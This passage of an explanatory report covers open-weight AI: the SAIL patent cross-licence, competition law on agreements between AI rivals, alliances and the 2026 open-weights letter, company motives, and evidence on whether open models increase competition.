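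OpenGPT-X avoided some of these arguments because its ten German partners divided the work in their grant agreement. TU Dresden, for example, handled evaluation. A neutral host can also help. The National Library of Norway told the researchers that competing organisations had worked together through the library because it couldn't favour any of them.

Linåker and colleagues attribute the pattern to the nature of the work. Programmers can improve one part of a software library, or add a test, without changing the rest. A training run is much harder for equal partners to divide because it needs one expensive computer cluster and one set of choices about data. This helps explain why foundations mostly host software while models tend to have an owner.

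The study covers only 14 projects and relies on insiders' accounts of them. One author works for Hugging Face, which led two of the projects. The study is good evidence of who makes decisions in such projects, but it doesn't establish which form of organisation produces the best models.

### Sharing patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even if they came up with it independently, so developers who publish their code or weights can still infringe someone's patent. In April 2026, Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), whose members license certain AI patents to each other. It had 11 members by November, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026).

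SAIL is more precisely a cross-licence, though CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as a patent pool. Its members pay a flat $25,000 a year and charge each other no royalties, whereas pools usually bundle patents and collect royalties from anyone who needs them.

Lawyers can work out what a member has licensed in three steps:

1. They start with every patent the member owns or has the right to license during its membership, whatever the subject.
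2. They identify the activities that SAIL covers. These are making and providing foundation models, and the software and services that support them. The agreement excludes hardware, user interfaces, end-user applications and versions for a particular field.
3. They keep only the patents that somebody would infringe by carrying out a covered activity. Other members may use these patents, but only for that activity.

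Suppose IBM held one patent on a method for training language models and another on a chip design. SAIL would give Meta the right to use the training method for a general-purpose model, but not the chip design. Supporting software includes tools for testing, monitoring and controlling models, so a member that patents a new safeguard would generally have to let the other members use it.

SAIL claims more than 68,000 patents on its home page, but that figure greatly overstates what members share because it counts their patents on all subjects. In *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, Scherer (2026) cites an analysis from the time of the launch, which found that only about 4.3% of IBM's patents and 3% of Microsoft's would qualify. Together, the two companies would still supply almost 92% of the qualifying patents, while Anthropic would supply only 0.3%.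 The total count almost doubled when Canon joined, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP*, but Canon is best known for cameras and printers, and SAIL's terms exclude hardware.

A member that leaves SAIL normally loses its licence to other members' patents, but the licence it granted them lasts for the life of its own patents, even if it sells them. Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained* calls this asymmetry the crux of the agreement. Without it, a company could use other members' patents for a few years, then leave and start suing. A member that has paid for at least three years and withdraws voluntarily keeps its rights to patents dating from before its exit. If another company buys a member, both must normally be in SAIL within six months or the member loses its rights, although purchases by financial investors are exempt.

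Members may still sue each other, but a member that sues another over covered technology, or challenges the other's patents in court without having been sued first, can lose its licence from that member after 30 days' notice. The member it sued keeps the right to use the suing company's patents.

Non-members get almost nothing directly from SAIL. A start-up outside SAIL that fine-tunes an open-weight model has whatever patent rights come with that model's licence, but SAIL gives it no others. Even members' customers receive no licence of their own, though US law often protects someone who buys a product from a licensed seller. Members can still license their patents to outsiders separately. The agreement opens access to these patents only for those who join, although Shared AI License Foundation (2026) said when announcing the project that opening access would help share the benefits of AI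 broadly.

SAIL's protection against "patent trolls", firms that buy patents mainly to sue over them, is also partial. A troll has no products to protect, so it has no reason to join. SAIL helps only if the troll buys a patent from a member, because the other members keep their right to use it after the sale. It doesn't affect the patents that trolls already hold, and it doesn't pay for anyone's legal defence.

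SAIL is modelled on the Open Invention Network, which has protected Linux and related software since 2005 and has more than 4,000 member organisations. Open Invention Network (2026) introduced fees in January, but small businesses and individuals still join free. The network publishes lists of the software packages it covers, whereas SAIL relies on a general definition of a foundation model, including training on "broad data at scale", that lawyers could interpret differently. A small developer of open models would find the older network cheaper to join and its coverage easier to check, but that network wasn't designed around AI models.

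### What competition law allows

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals because such agreements can raise prices or reduce customers' choice. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or to raise them by limiting output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company found liable in a private antitrust lawsuit normally pays three times the damage it caused.

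The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lowers the antitrust risk of joint research by guaranteeing that courts will apply the rule of reason. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing also limit their liability to actual damages. In 2004 Congress extended the protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. To qualify, a standards body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, decisions by consensus and a right of appeal. MCP might not qualify, since its two lead maintainers can veto decisions. Failing to qualify wouldn't make its work illegal, because most standard-setting is already legal under ordinary antitrust law.

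The Act excludes exchanges of price or cost information that the research doesn't need. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict or require the sharing of products developed outside the joint project. Two companies could therefore have the Act's protection while studying together how fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, but a promise to each other to release or withhold the weights of models they developed separately would fall outside it.

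Companies have less official guidance on cooperating with competitors than they used to. From 2000, federal guidelines explained how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department assessed such cooperation, and included a "safety zone" for many projects whose members held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the document was out of date, and offered no replacement at the time. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the withdrawal. It didn't change the law, but it left companies to rely on statutes and court decisions. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but this takes time and requires them to disclose the plan.

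The European Union's rules are more detailed. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but a 2023 regulation exempts many joint research projects. Competitors can normally use the exemption if their combined market share is 25% or less and all partners get access to the results. They lose it if they prevent each other from doing independent research in unrelated fields or limit their output. Under the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, standards bodies can comply by keeping participation open, the process transparent and adoption voluntary, and by giving access to the standard on fair terms. An AI group above the 25% limit isn't automatically illegal, but it has to justify its project case by case.

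An agreement to withhold models is much riskier than any of this because it deliberately keeps a product from customers, whereas joint research can give them something new. If five leading developers agreed not to release the weights of their most capable models for two years, a hospital that wanted to run such a model on its own computers would have to rent a closed one instead, perhaps from one of the same five companies. A court could treat the agreement as a limit on output, which the law punishes severely.

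The companies would reply that they were preventing serious harm. US courts have been sceptical of similar arguments. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheaply made, dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI developers could argue that their case is different, since a released model can't be recalled and may harm people who never bought it, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk.

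A European case shows that technical cooperation between rivals can be partly lawful and partly unlawful. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. In 2021 the European Commission accepted some of their joint work, including a standard filler neck and the development of shared software. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total because the companies had also agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the others.

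EU law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. AI companies that agreed to withhold models might meet the first condition if they had strong evidence that releasing them was dangerous. They would find it harder to show that the agreement was necessary, because each company can decide to withhold its own model without one.

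Companies that worry about open release therefore have legally safer options. They can develop tests together, publish the results, and decide separately what to release. They can also jointly ask lawmakers to restrict releases, since US law generally protects joint lobbying even when the restrictions would benefit the companies.

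## Who joins, who stays out, and what they gain

Because US law generally protects joint lobbying, companies risk little by campaigning together for open models. In the summer of 2026, more than 270 organisations signed an open letter supporting open models. Fewer than half as many have joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members are supposed to share tools and research.

### Three lists compared

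The table shows which of nine leading companies appear on each of three lists: the founders in the AI Alliance's launch announcement, the signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and the members in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

| | AI Alliance founders | Open-weights letter | Open Secure AI Alliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the list | 5 December 2023 | 27 August 2026 | 25 October 2026 |
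| Number of names | 57 | 273 | 122 |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | No |

Only eight organisations appear on all three lists: IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, Hugging Face, Dell, Intel, LangChain, ServiceNow and the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face may not stay independent for long, since Nvidia was still waiting to complete its $12.93 billion purchase of the company in December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

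The totals slightly overstate the number of independent companies because they count both Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and both IBM and Red Hat. A firm can also be a member when its parent company is not. The security alliance includes Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, but not Google itself.

The date of a list matters because both 2026 lists grew quickly. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) counted 25 signatories on 24 July, the day the letter came out. Other counts for that day range from about 20 to 32, probably because companies were still signing. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reported more than 50 names by Saturday 25 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), a post of 2 August, put the number at 235. Google and OpenAI signed during the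 first weekend, so early headlines about their absence soon went out of date.

The security alliance grew quickly for about a week and then almost stopped growing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* reported more than 30 companies at the alliance's launch on 27 July. Eight days later, Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* claimed more than 120 members. Amazon joined that day, although Nvidia now calls it, like every other member, an "inaugural" partner. The late October list has hardly more members than Nvidia claimed in August.

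Slow vetting may explain some of this. Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said in October that the Linux Foundation was working through a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants, Tech.eu reports. He was answering a question about OpenAI's absence, but he didn't say OpenAI was in the queue.

The kinds of organisation involved have also changed. Universities made up about a third of the AI Alliance's founders, but none appears on either of the 2026 lists. Venture-capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter, as did companies that mainly use AI rather than develop it, such as DoorDash and Comcast.

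DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, four of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, are on none of the lists. Their absence from the letter is unsurprising, since it was a campaign for American leadership. Their absence from the security alliance is more awkward, because Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM 5.2 to investigate the July break-in after closed models refused the work, and NVIDIA cites this episode as a reason to form the alliance. Weatherford said the vetting was necessary partly because members might not want certain organisations to take part.

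### Closed developers do join some groups

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do take part in shared security work as founding members of Akrites, a project that the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026 to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Joining is a much larger commitment than signing a letter. Each member has to lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026).

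The three companies are also platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, which manages the Model Context Protocol, as PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI* reported. Both groups help closed developers, because these developers' products run on open-source software and a common connector makes their models more useful to customers. The Open Secure AI Alliance also shares tools, but it asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets", which helps the closed developers' competitors. This is a plausible reason for the three companies to stay out, though Google and OpenAI have open-weight models of their own.

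### How a free model can sell chips

How a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Companies that sell chips, cloud computing or technical services gain when AI models are cheap, because customers use these products together with models.

Suppose a hospital group spends $100,000 a month on AI. It starts with a closed model, then moves to an equally good open-weight model rented from a hosting company. All the numbers are invented.

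| | Paid closed model | Free open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Part that pays for computing | $4 | $4 |
| Part that goes to the model's developer | $6 | $0 |
| Part that goes to hosting and support | $0 | $1 |
| Tokens the budget buys | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| Monthly income from computing | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Monthly income of the model's developer | $60,000 | $0 |
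| Monthly income from hosting and support | $0 | $20,000 |

The hospital group spends the same amount and gets twice as much AI. Income from computing doubles because the developer no longer takes most of each payment. In general, if a customer has a budget *B*, and each unit costs *c* for computing plus a margin *m* for everything else, the sellers of computing receive

*B* × *c* / (*c* + *m*).

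Chip companies get 40% of the budget when the margin on models is $6 and 80% when it is $1. This gives a chip company a reason to give away models, or to help others do so, even if it earns nothing from them.

This result depends on the fixed budget. If the hospital group needs only 10 billion tokens, it will spend $50,000 on the open model and save the other half. Income from computing will then stay at $40,000, or could fall if the open model is smaller and needs fewer chips. Sellers of computing gain only if lower prices lead people to use enough additional AI.

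The comparison also depends on how the closed developer would have spent its $60,000. Closed developers buy a lot of chips to train their next models. If this one spent more than $40,000 on training, chip-makers and cloud companies would earn more in total from the closed model than from the free one, unless the open model's developer also spent heavily on training. A chip company should therefore want cheap models to be available, but not want to ruin its customers who sell expensive ones.

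### Nvidia, IBM and Meta

Nvidia's public position closely fits this reasoning. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July 2026 that wider use of capable models, open or closed, increases demand for Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*. The company has also said repeatedly that the world needs both open and closed models.

Nvidia sells hardware alongside free software too. It promotes OpenShell, an open-source program that limits what an AI agent can do on a computer, as part of a design that includes three of its processors, Rubin, Vera and BlueField. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said agents would "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud are among the companies working with the design, so Nvidia has customers on both sides of the argument about open weights.

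Competition over chips may also help explain why Nvidia wasn't a founder of the AI Alliance. Its competitors AMD, Intel and Cerebras all were. Nvidia gains from cheap models, but one of the alliance's founding objectives was better software for running AI on different companies' chips, which would make it easier for customers to replace Nvidia's.

IBM stands to gain mainly by selling hosting and support. It sells business software and consulting, and it owns Red Hat, which charges companies for supporting open-source programs. Mark Beccue, an analyst at Futurum Group, pointed out in TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI* that free software usually comes without such support and that many companies lack the experts to manage on their own. At the alliance's launch, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, spoke about safety, accountability and scientific rigour rather than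 sales, so this motive is an inference from IBM's business.

Meta fits less well because it makes nearly all its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained its reasoning in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024. He wrote that Meta's business didn't depend on selling access to models, so releasing Llama didn't reduce its revenue as a release would for a closed developer. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta's apps had depended on Apple's phones. In this account, a model is an input to Meta's products, so Meta benefits if outsiders improve it or make it cheaper to run.

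Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told TechTarget that Meta had missed its chance to lead in AI and so was getting others to join it, an explanation he called cynical. It is compatible with Zuckerberg's explanation, because a company that is behind loses little by giving its model away, and a good free model makes it harder for the leaders to charge high prices.

### Universities, start-ups and non-profits

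Universities need access to models and computers that they can't afford to build. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher and former White House adviser, said that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research". A researcher may therefore value open weights without caring whether an alliance member released them.

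When the AI Alliance began, the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay hoped to work on speech and language models for more languages and accents. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste wanted its network of scientists to have access to AI wherever they lived. The US National Science Foundation planned to distribute the alliance's tools through its National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and software. At the launch, most of the universities promised no specific contribution in return.

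Many start-ups sell complements on a smaller scale. LlamaIndex makes software that connects language models to a company's private data. Its chief executive said it supported open models because developers needed a range of choices. More models also mean more potential customers for its software and less risk that one large vendor will build the same feature into its own product. The investors who signed the 2026 letter also benefit if the companies they fund don't have to pay high prices for models.

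Openness can be a form of marketing for a smaller model developer. The Canadian company Cohere sells North, an AI product for businesses, and also releases the weights of some of its models. Nichols reports that co-founder Nick Frosst said the releases were partly a way to get the models into consumers' hands. Frosst also argued that the people who use the technology should control it. Cohere can hold both views sincerely, and wide use of its free models may bring it customers for North.

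Non-profits need users, projects and influence. MLCommons builds tests of AI performance and safety, which become standards only if many organisations adopt them. The Linux Foundation offered the AI Alliance a neutral home for shared software in 2023, and it now runs the Open Secure AI Alliance. New projects can bring such a foundation more members and dues, so it too has an interest in open technology, even though it doesn't sell models or chips.

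### What a closed developer gains by signing

Google and OpenAI earn money from closed models, yet both signed the letter, which cost them very little.

Signing may also protect the open-weight models that Google and OpenAI already have. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. A broad restriction on open weights could affect both, even if the government introduced it mainly because of Chinese competitors. The signatories defended distillation as a technique but condemned unlawful copying of closed models, so OpenAI could sign without withdrawing its complaints about Chinese developers.

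Willison called the signatories' worry about government limits reasonable because the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 had recently shown that the US government could restrict closed models too. A closed developer might want to discourage such limits before they reach its own models.

Signing also helped Google and OpenAI politically. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had suggested that safety rules could help the largest AI companies by making it harder for competitors to release models, and signing helped the two companies avoid that accusation. Anthropic received more of the criticism because it was the only frontier developer that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

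Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that his company had never called for a ban on open models. He described less capable ones as "a public good" but wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful ones dangerous. He therefore disagreed with the letter less than Anthropic's isolation suggests.

Anthropic's refusal also shows that a company's source of income doesn't fully predict its position. Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on selling access to closed models, and in July 2026 both were preparing to sell shares to the public, but only OpenAI signed. They differed partly because OpenAI had gpt-oss to protect. Amodei's safety concerns may explain some of the remaining difference, and the two companies may also have judged the political benefit of signing differently.

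### Meta's change of position

Meta's recent releases are a harder test of the complement motive. For several years the company published the weights of its main Llama models, but in April 2026 it launched a new line with Muse Spark, whose weights it kept private. It signed the open-weights letter in July and released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August.

Any explanation of Meta's release policy has to include what a company gives up by releasing a model. Advertising was Meta's main business throughout this period, so if that alone had determined its policy, it should have kept publishing its best models. A company gives up little by releasing a model that is behind the leaders', but keeping a competitive model private may give its own apps a feature that rivals can't copy, or give it a service to sell.

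Zuckerberg gave a different reason for caution in July 2025, when he wrote that more powerful AI would create new safety problems and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Either reason would lead Meta to keep some of its strongest models closed while releasing others, so we can't tell from the mix of open and closed Muse models which one matters more. Meta signed the letter less than four months after it launched a closed model, which suggests that support for an alliance or a letter is a poor guide to what a company will release next.

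### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI seemed to reverse its position within a week, but the quotations from its executives and spokesperson suggest a smaller change:

- **January 2025:** After DeepSeek's success, chief executive Sam Altman admits that OpenAI has been "on the wrong side of history" about opening its models, as Fortune (2025) later recalled.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss.
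- **22 July 2026:** Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.
- **23 July:** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tells journalists that "having more models is a good thing", without directly rejecting a ban on Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026).
- **24 July:** The letter appears without OpenAI's name. Altman says he wants the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary AI and welcomes Huang's post about the letter, according to 杨, in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*.
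- **25–26 July:** OpenAI signs.
- **27 July:** Nvidia launches the Open Secure AI Alliance without OpenAI.

Axios headlined its 22 July report "OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models", which was stronger than what OpenAI had said. An OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national system to test new models quickly. A company can want such tests and still oppose a ban, so OpenAI could sign the letter without contradicting that statement.

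OpenAI's business didn't change in those few days, so the complement motive can't explain the timing. Political pressure can explain it, as can how little signing required of the company. OpenAI's absence from the security alliance is consistent with this, because it supported open weights in public where that required no further work. But it was also contributing engineers to Akrites, so reluctance to share work can't be the whole explanation.

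### The critique of corporate openness

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argue in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that these motives undermine the case for "open" AI more generally. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2024. The researchers accept that openness can make systems more transparent and let people reuse and extend them, but they say it doesn't give people the main things they need to build a large model from scratch. Those are computing power, data and skilled labour, and a few companies control much of each.

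They also argue that openness can strengthen those companies. Meta developed PyTorch, and Google developed TensorFlow, a similar free program. Developers who learn such a program work the way its creator prefers, so the creator can more easily use their improvements and hire people who already know its tools. The company can also call its products open when it asks lawmakers for lighter rules.

The hospital example supports part of this critique. After the switch, $80,000 of every $100,000 still goes to sellers of computing, who may be among the largest companies in the world. Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face also supports it, since the leading seller of AI chips would own the main download site for open models. The critique fits some open models less well. For example, researchers can study how IFM trained K2 Horizon, though they still need a great many chips to repeat the training.

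Defenders of open release can accept that companies act from self-interest and still argue that the public benefits. The hospital group gets twice as much AI for its money whether Nvidia wants to help hospitals or sell chips. Released models also remain available if a company's motives change. Meta has changed its policy, but it can't withdraw the copies of Llama that people have already downloaded.

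This reply is strong for models that companies have already released. It is weaker on the concern about who controls computing, because releasing a free model doesn't change that. It also can't justify the companies' claims about policy. Nvidia would gain from light rules on open models, and closed developers would gain if the government restricted the free models they compete with. These interests don't make either side's claims false, but Nvidia's assurances about the safety of open models and the closed developers' warnings both need independent evidence.

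A company that releases models for commercial reasons can stop when those reasons change, or attach conditions that suit it. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask for permission, which excluded its largest competitors but almost nobody else. A hospital running Llama could ignore that clause, but it has no assurance that Meta will publish the weights of a successor. It may eventually have to switch to another developer's model or keep using an old one.

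## Does open release increase competition?

A hospital that wants to leave its AI supplier needs somewhere else to go. Supporters of open release say that published weights give customers more alternatives, and their argument has three premises:

1. Open weights let more firms offer capable models.
2. More suppliers mean lower prices and less lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier once a business has built on its product.
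3. Users receive the gains, and the owners of chips and cloud computing do not capture them.

The companies behind the July 2026 letter went further, saying in the text Microsoft published that they expected open weights to create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as among model developers. The evidence is good for the first premise, mixed for the second and weakest for the third.

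### How far open models trail closed ones

Companies can offer an openly released model without training one themselves, so a release adds suppliers almost immediately. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026) noted the same day that seven providers were already selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use many models through one interface.

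These suppliers put pressure on closed developers only if the model is good enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its researchers worked this out in four steps:

1. They combined each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.
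2. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they picked the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
3. They looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better than that one.
4. They counted the days since that date and averaged the results.

The gap is shorter because it counts only significant differences in score. The scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

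By the stricter count, for example, Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, was already at least five months behind when it came out in April 2026. It scored 151.6, which was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5).

Epoch previously estimated that open models lagged the frontier by three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Open developers are close behind the frontier, but these figures give no sign that they are about to overtake it.

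The true gap is probably wider than four months. Epoch's researchers point out that closed developers don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a smaller gap using a different index of public benchmarks, on which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

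A firm that uses AI to sort invoices can tolerate a seven-month delay, but one that sells a coding tool may not be able to. That is changing as open models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

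The first premise therefore holds for a large and growing range of work. However, the seven companies selling Kimi K3 were all hosting a model from one developer, Moonshot, and they depend on it for the next version.

### Prices, hosts and switching

DeepSeek's R1 is the best example of an open model undercutting closed ones on price. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science, but a million tokens of output cost $2.19, against $60 for o1-preview.

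Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used OpenRouter's records to study the wider market. They found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, and they attribute the low price of open models to competition among hosts. Yet customers bought 80% of their tokens from closed models. At six times the price, that gives closed developers about 96% of the revenue.

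Some of these customers chose a closed model that cost more and scored lower than an available open one. Nagle and Yue calculated how much these customers would have saved by switching, then scaled the result to the whole market. Their preferred estimate of the savings is $24.8 billion for 2025, within a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

That figure is uncertain, because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market and the calculation assumes that customers should care only about price and benchmark scores. If benchmark scores overstate open models' abilities, as Epoch's researchers suspect, some of the "inferior" closed models were the better choice. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which has an interest in the result. The researchers themselves say that customers may have good reasons for staying with closed models, such as trust or the cost of switching. Their finding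 is more useful as a reason to doubt the second premise, because it shows that a cheap alternative can exist for months without most customers using it.

Customers have since become more willing to switch, at least on OpenRouter. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, averaged 11% of all OpenRouter traffic in 2025 and have exceeded 30% every week since 8 February 2026, according to CNBC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. A separate Bloomberg count found that Chinese models handled roughly 60% of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). These numbers overstate the shift across the whole market. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people more willing than most to use open models, since its purpose is to make swapping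 easy.

A company's share of tokens can also differ from its share of spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the platform, describes the same split, with open models getting the cheap, high-volume work and closed models getting the tasks that customers value most. Competition is strong for the high-volume work but much weaker for the high-value tasks.

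Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a test case for an open model competing for high-value work. Moonshot priced it close to the closed models. The last column below shows the cost of running one standard set of tests. This is a fairer comparison than the price per token because some models use far more tokens to reach an answer.

| | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the test set |
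| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 | $15 | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 | $30 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5 | $25 | $3,753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 | $50 | $5,631 |

Kimi K3's output price is half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the tests on Kimi K3 cost only 29% less. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast. Taboga concludes that it was a near-frontier model "priced like one".

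Hosts did not undercut Moonshot at first either. Willison observed that most of the seven providers charged exactly Moonshot's price on the day the weights came out. The licence may be part of the reason. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot can therefore ask the larger hosts for a share of their income, which it couldn't do under a permissive licence like R1's. One day of prices is weak evidence, but the case suggests that the second premise depends on the licence as well as the number of hosts.

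Lock-in also has causes that open weights don't remove. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on publicly funded AI, describes one that affects programmers. The cheapest way to use a leading coding model is a monthly subscription, which works only inside the vendor's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and permissions. A programmer who prefers an open-source harness has to buy the same model through the API at several times the price.

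In WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, the founder of the start-up Comment.io said that Anthropic and OpenAI were subsidising their subscriptions to hook customers, and that he was staying with them for now. He said a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his team then spent two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. He expected the discounts to end, which is when an open alternative would be most useful to him.

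### Who keeps the savings

Share prices offer one way to see who investors thought would lose from open models. Taboga compared the days around the R1 and Kimi K3 releases:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
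| Z.AI (listed as Zhipu AI) | No data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 very cheaply, so investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips. Moonshot made no such claim. Two other Chinese developers, Z.AI and MiniMax, suffered the heaviest losses in July. They sell models and have little other business, whereas Alibaba, which also develops open models, has shops, a cloud business and millions of customers.

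Other news moved markets on the same days, including company results and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so the table can't establish what either release caused. Later events are better evidence about demand for AI chips, which did not fall in the 18 months after R1. Over the same period, use of open models rose sharply and use of closed models also grew. Taboga concludes that open models move profits between parts of the industry instead of eliminating them.

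Profits have moved towards concentrated markets. Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, of about 75% for the financial year that ended in January 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that competition in cloud computing was not working well and that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of the UK market.

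Open weights do little to solve either problem. Competition among a hundred hosts of the same model can reduce their profit margins to nothing, but each host still buys or rents chips at a price that includes Nvidia's profit margin. Hosts also need a lot of chips. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot itself temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all.

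The third premise is therefore false if it means that chip and cloud companies gain nothing, but a weaker version is still true. Lindy, an American start-up, says it saves millions by having moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that money stays with Lindy and perhaps its customers. Nobody has measured how such savings are divided across the whole economy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper broadly favourable to open models, acknowledges that studies of their economic impact are limited.

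### What openness rules can and cannot do

Governments can try to encourage open release by exempting open models from some duties, as the EU does in its AI Act. They then have to decide how open a model must be to qualify. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice as a game between two companies. A "generalist" has a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" wants to fine-tune it for one field, as a medical software firm might.

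The regulator first sets an openness threshold, θ, and a penalty, *p*, which stands for the cost of the duties that fall on models below the threshold. The companies then make three decisions:

1. They agree on the generalist's share, δ, of the revenue from a closed model.
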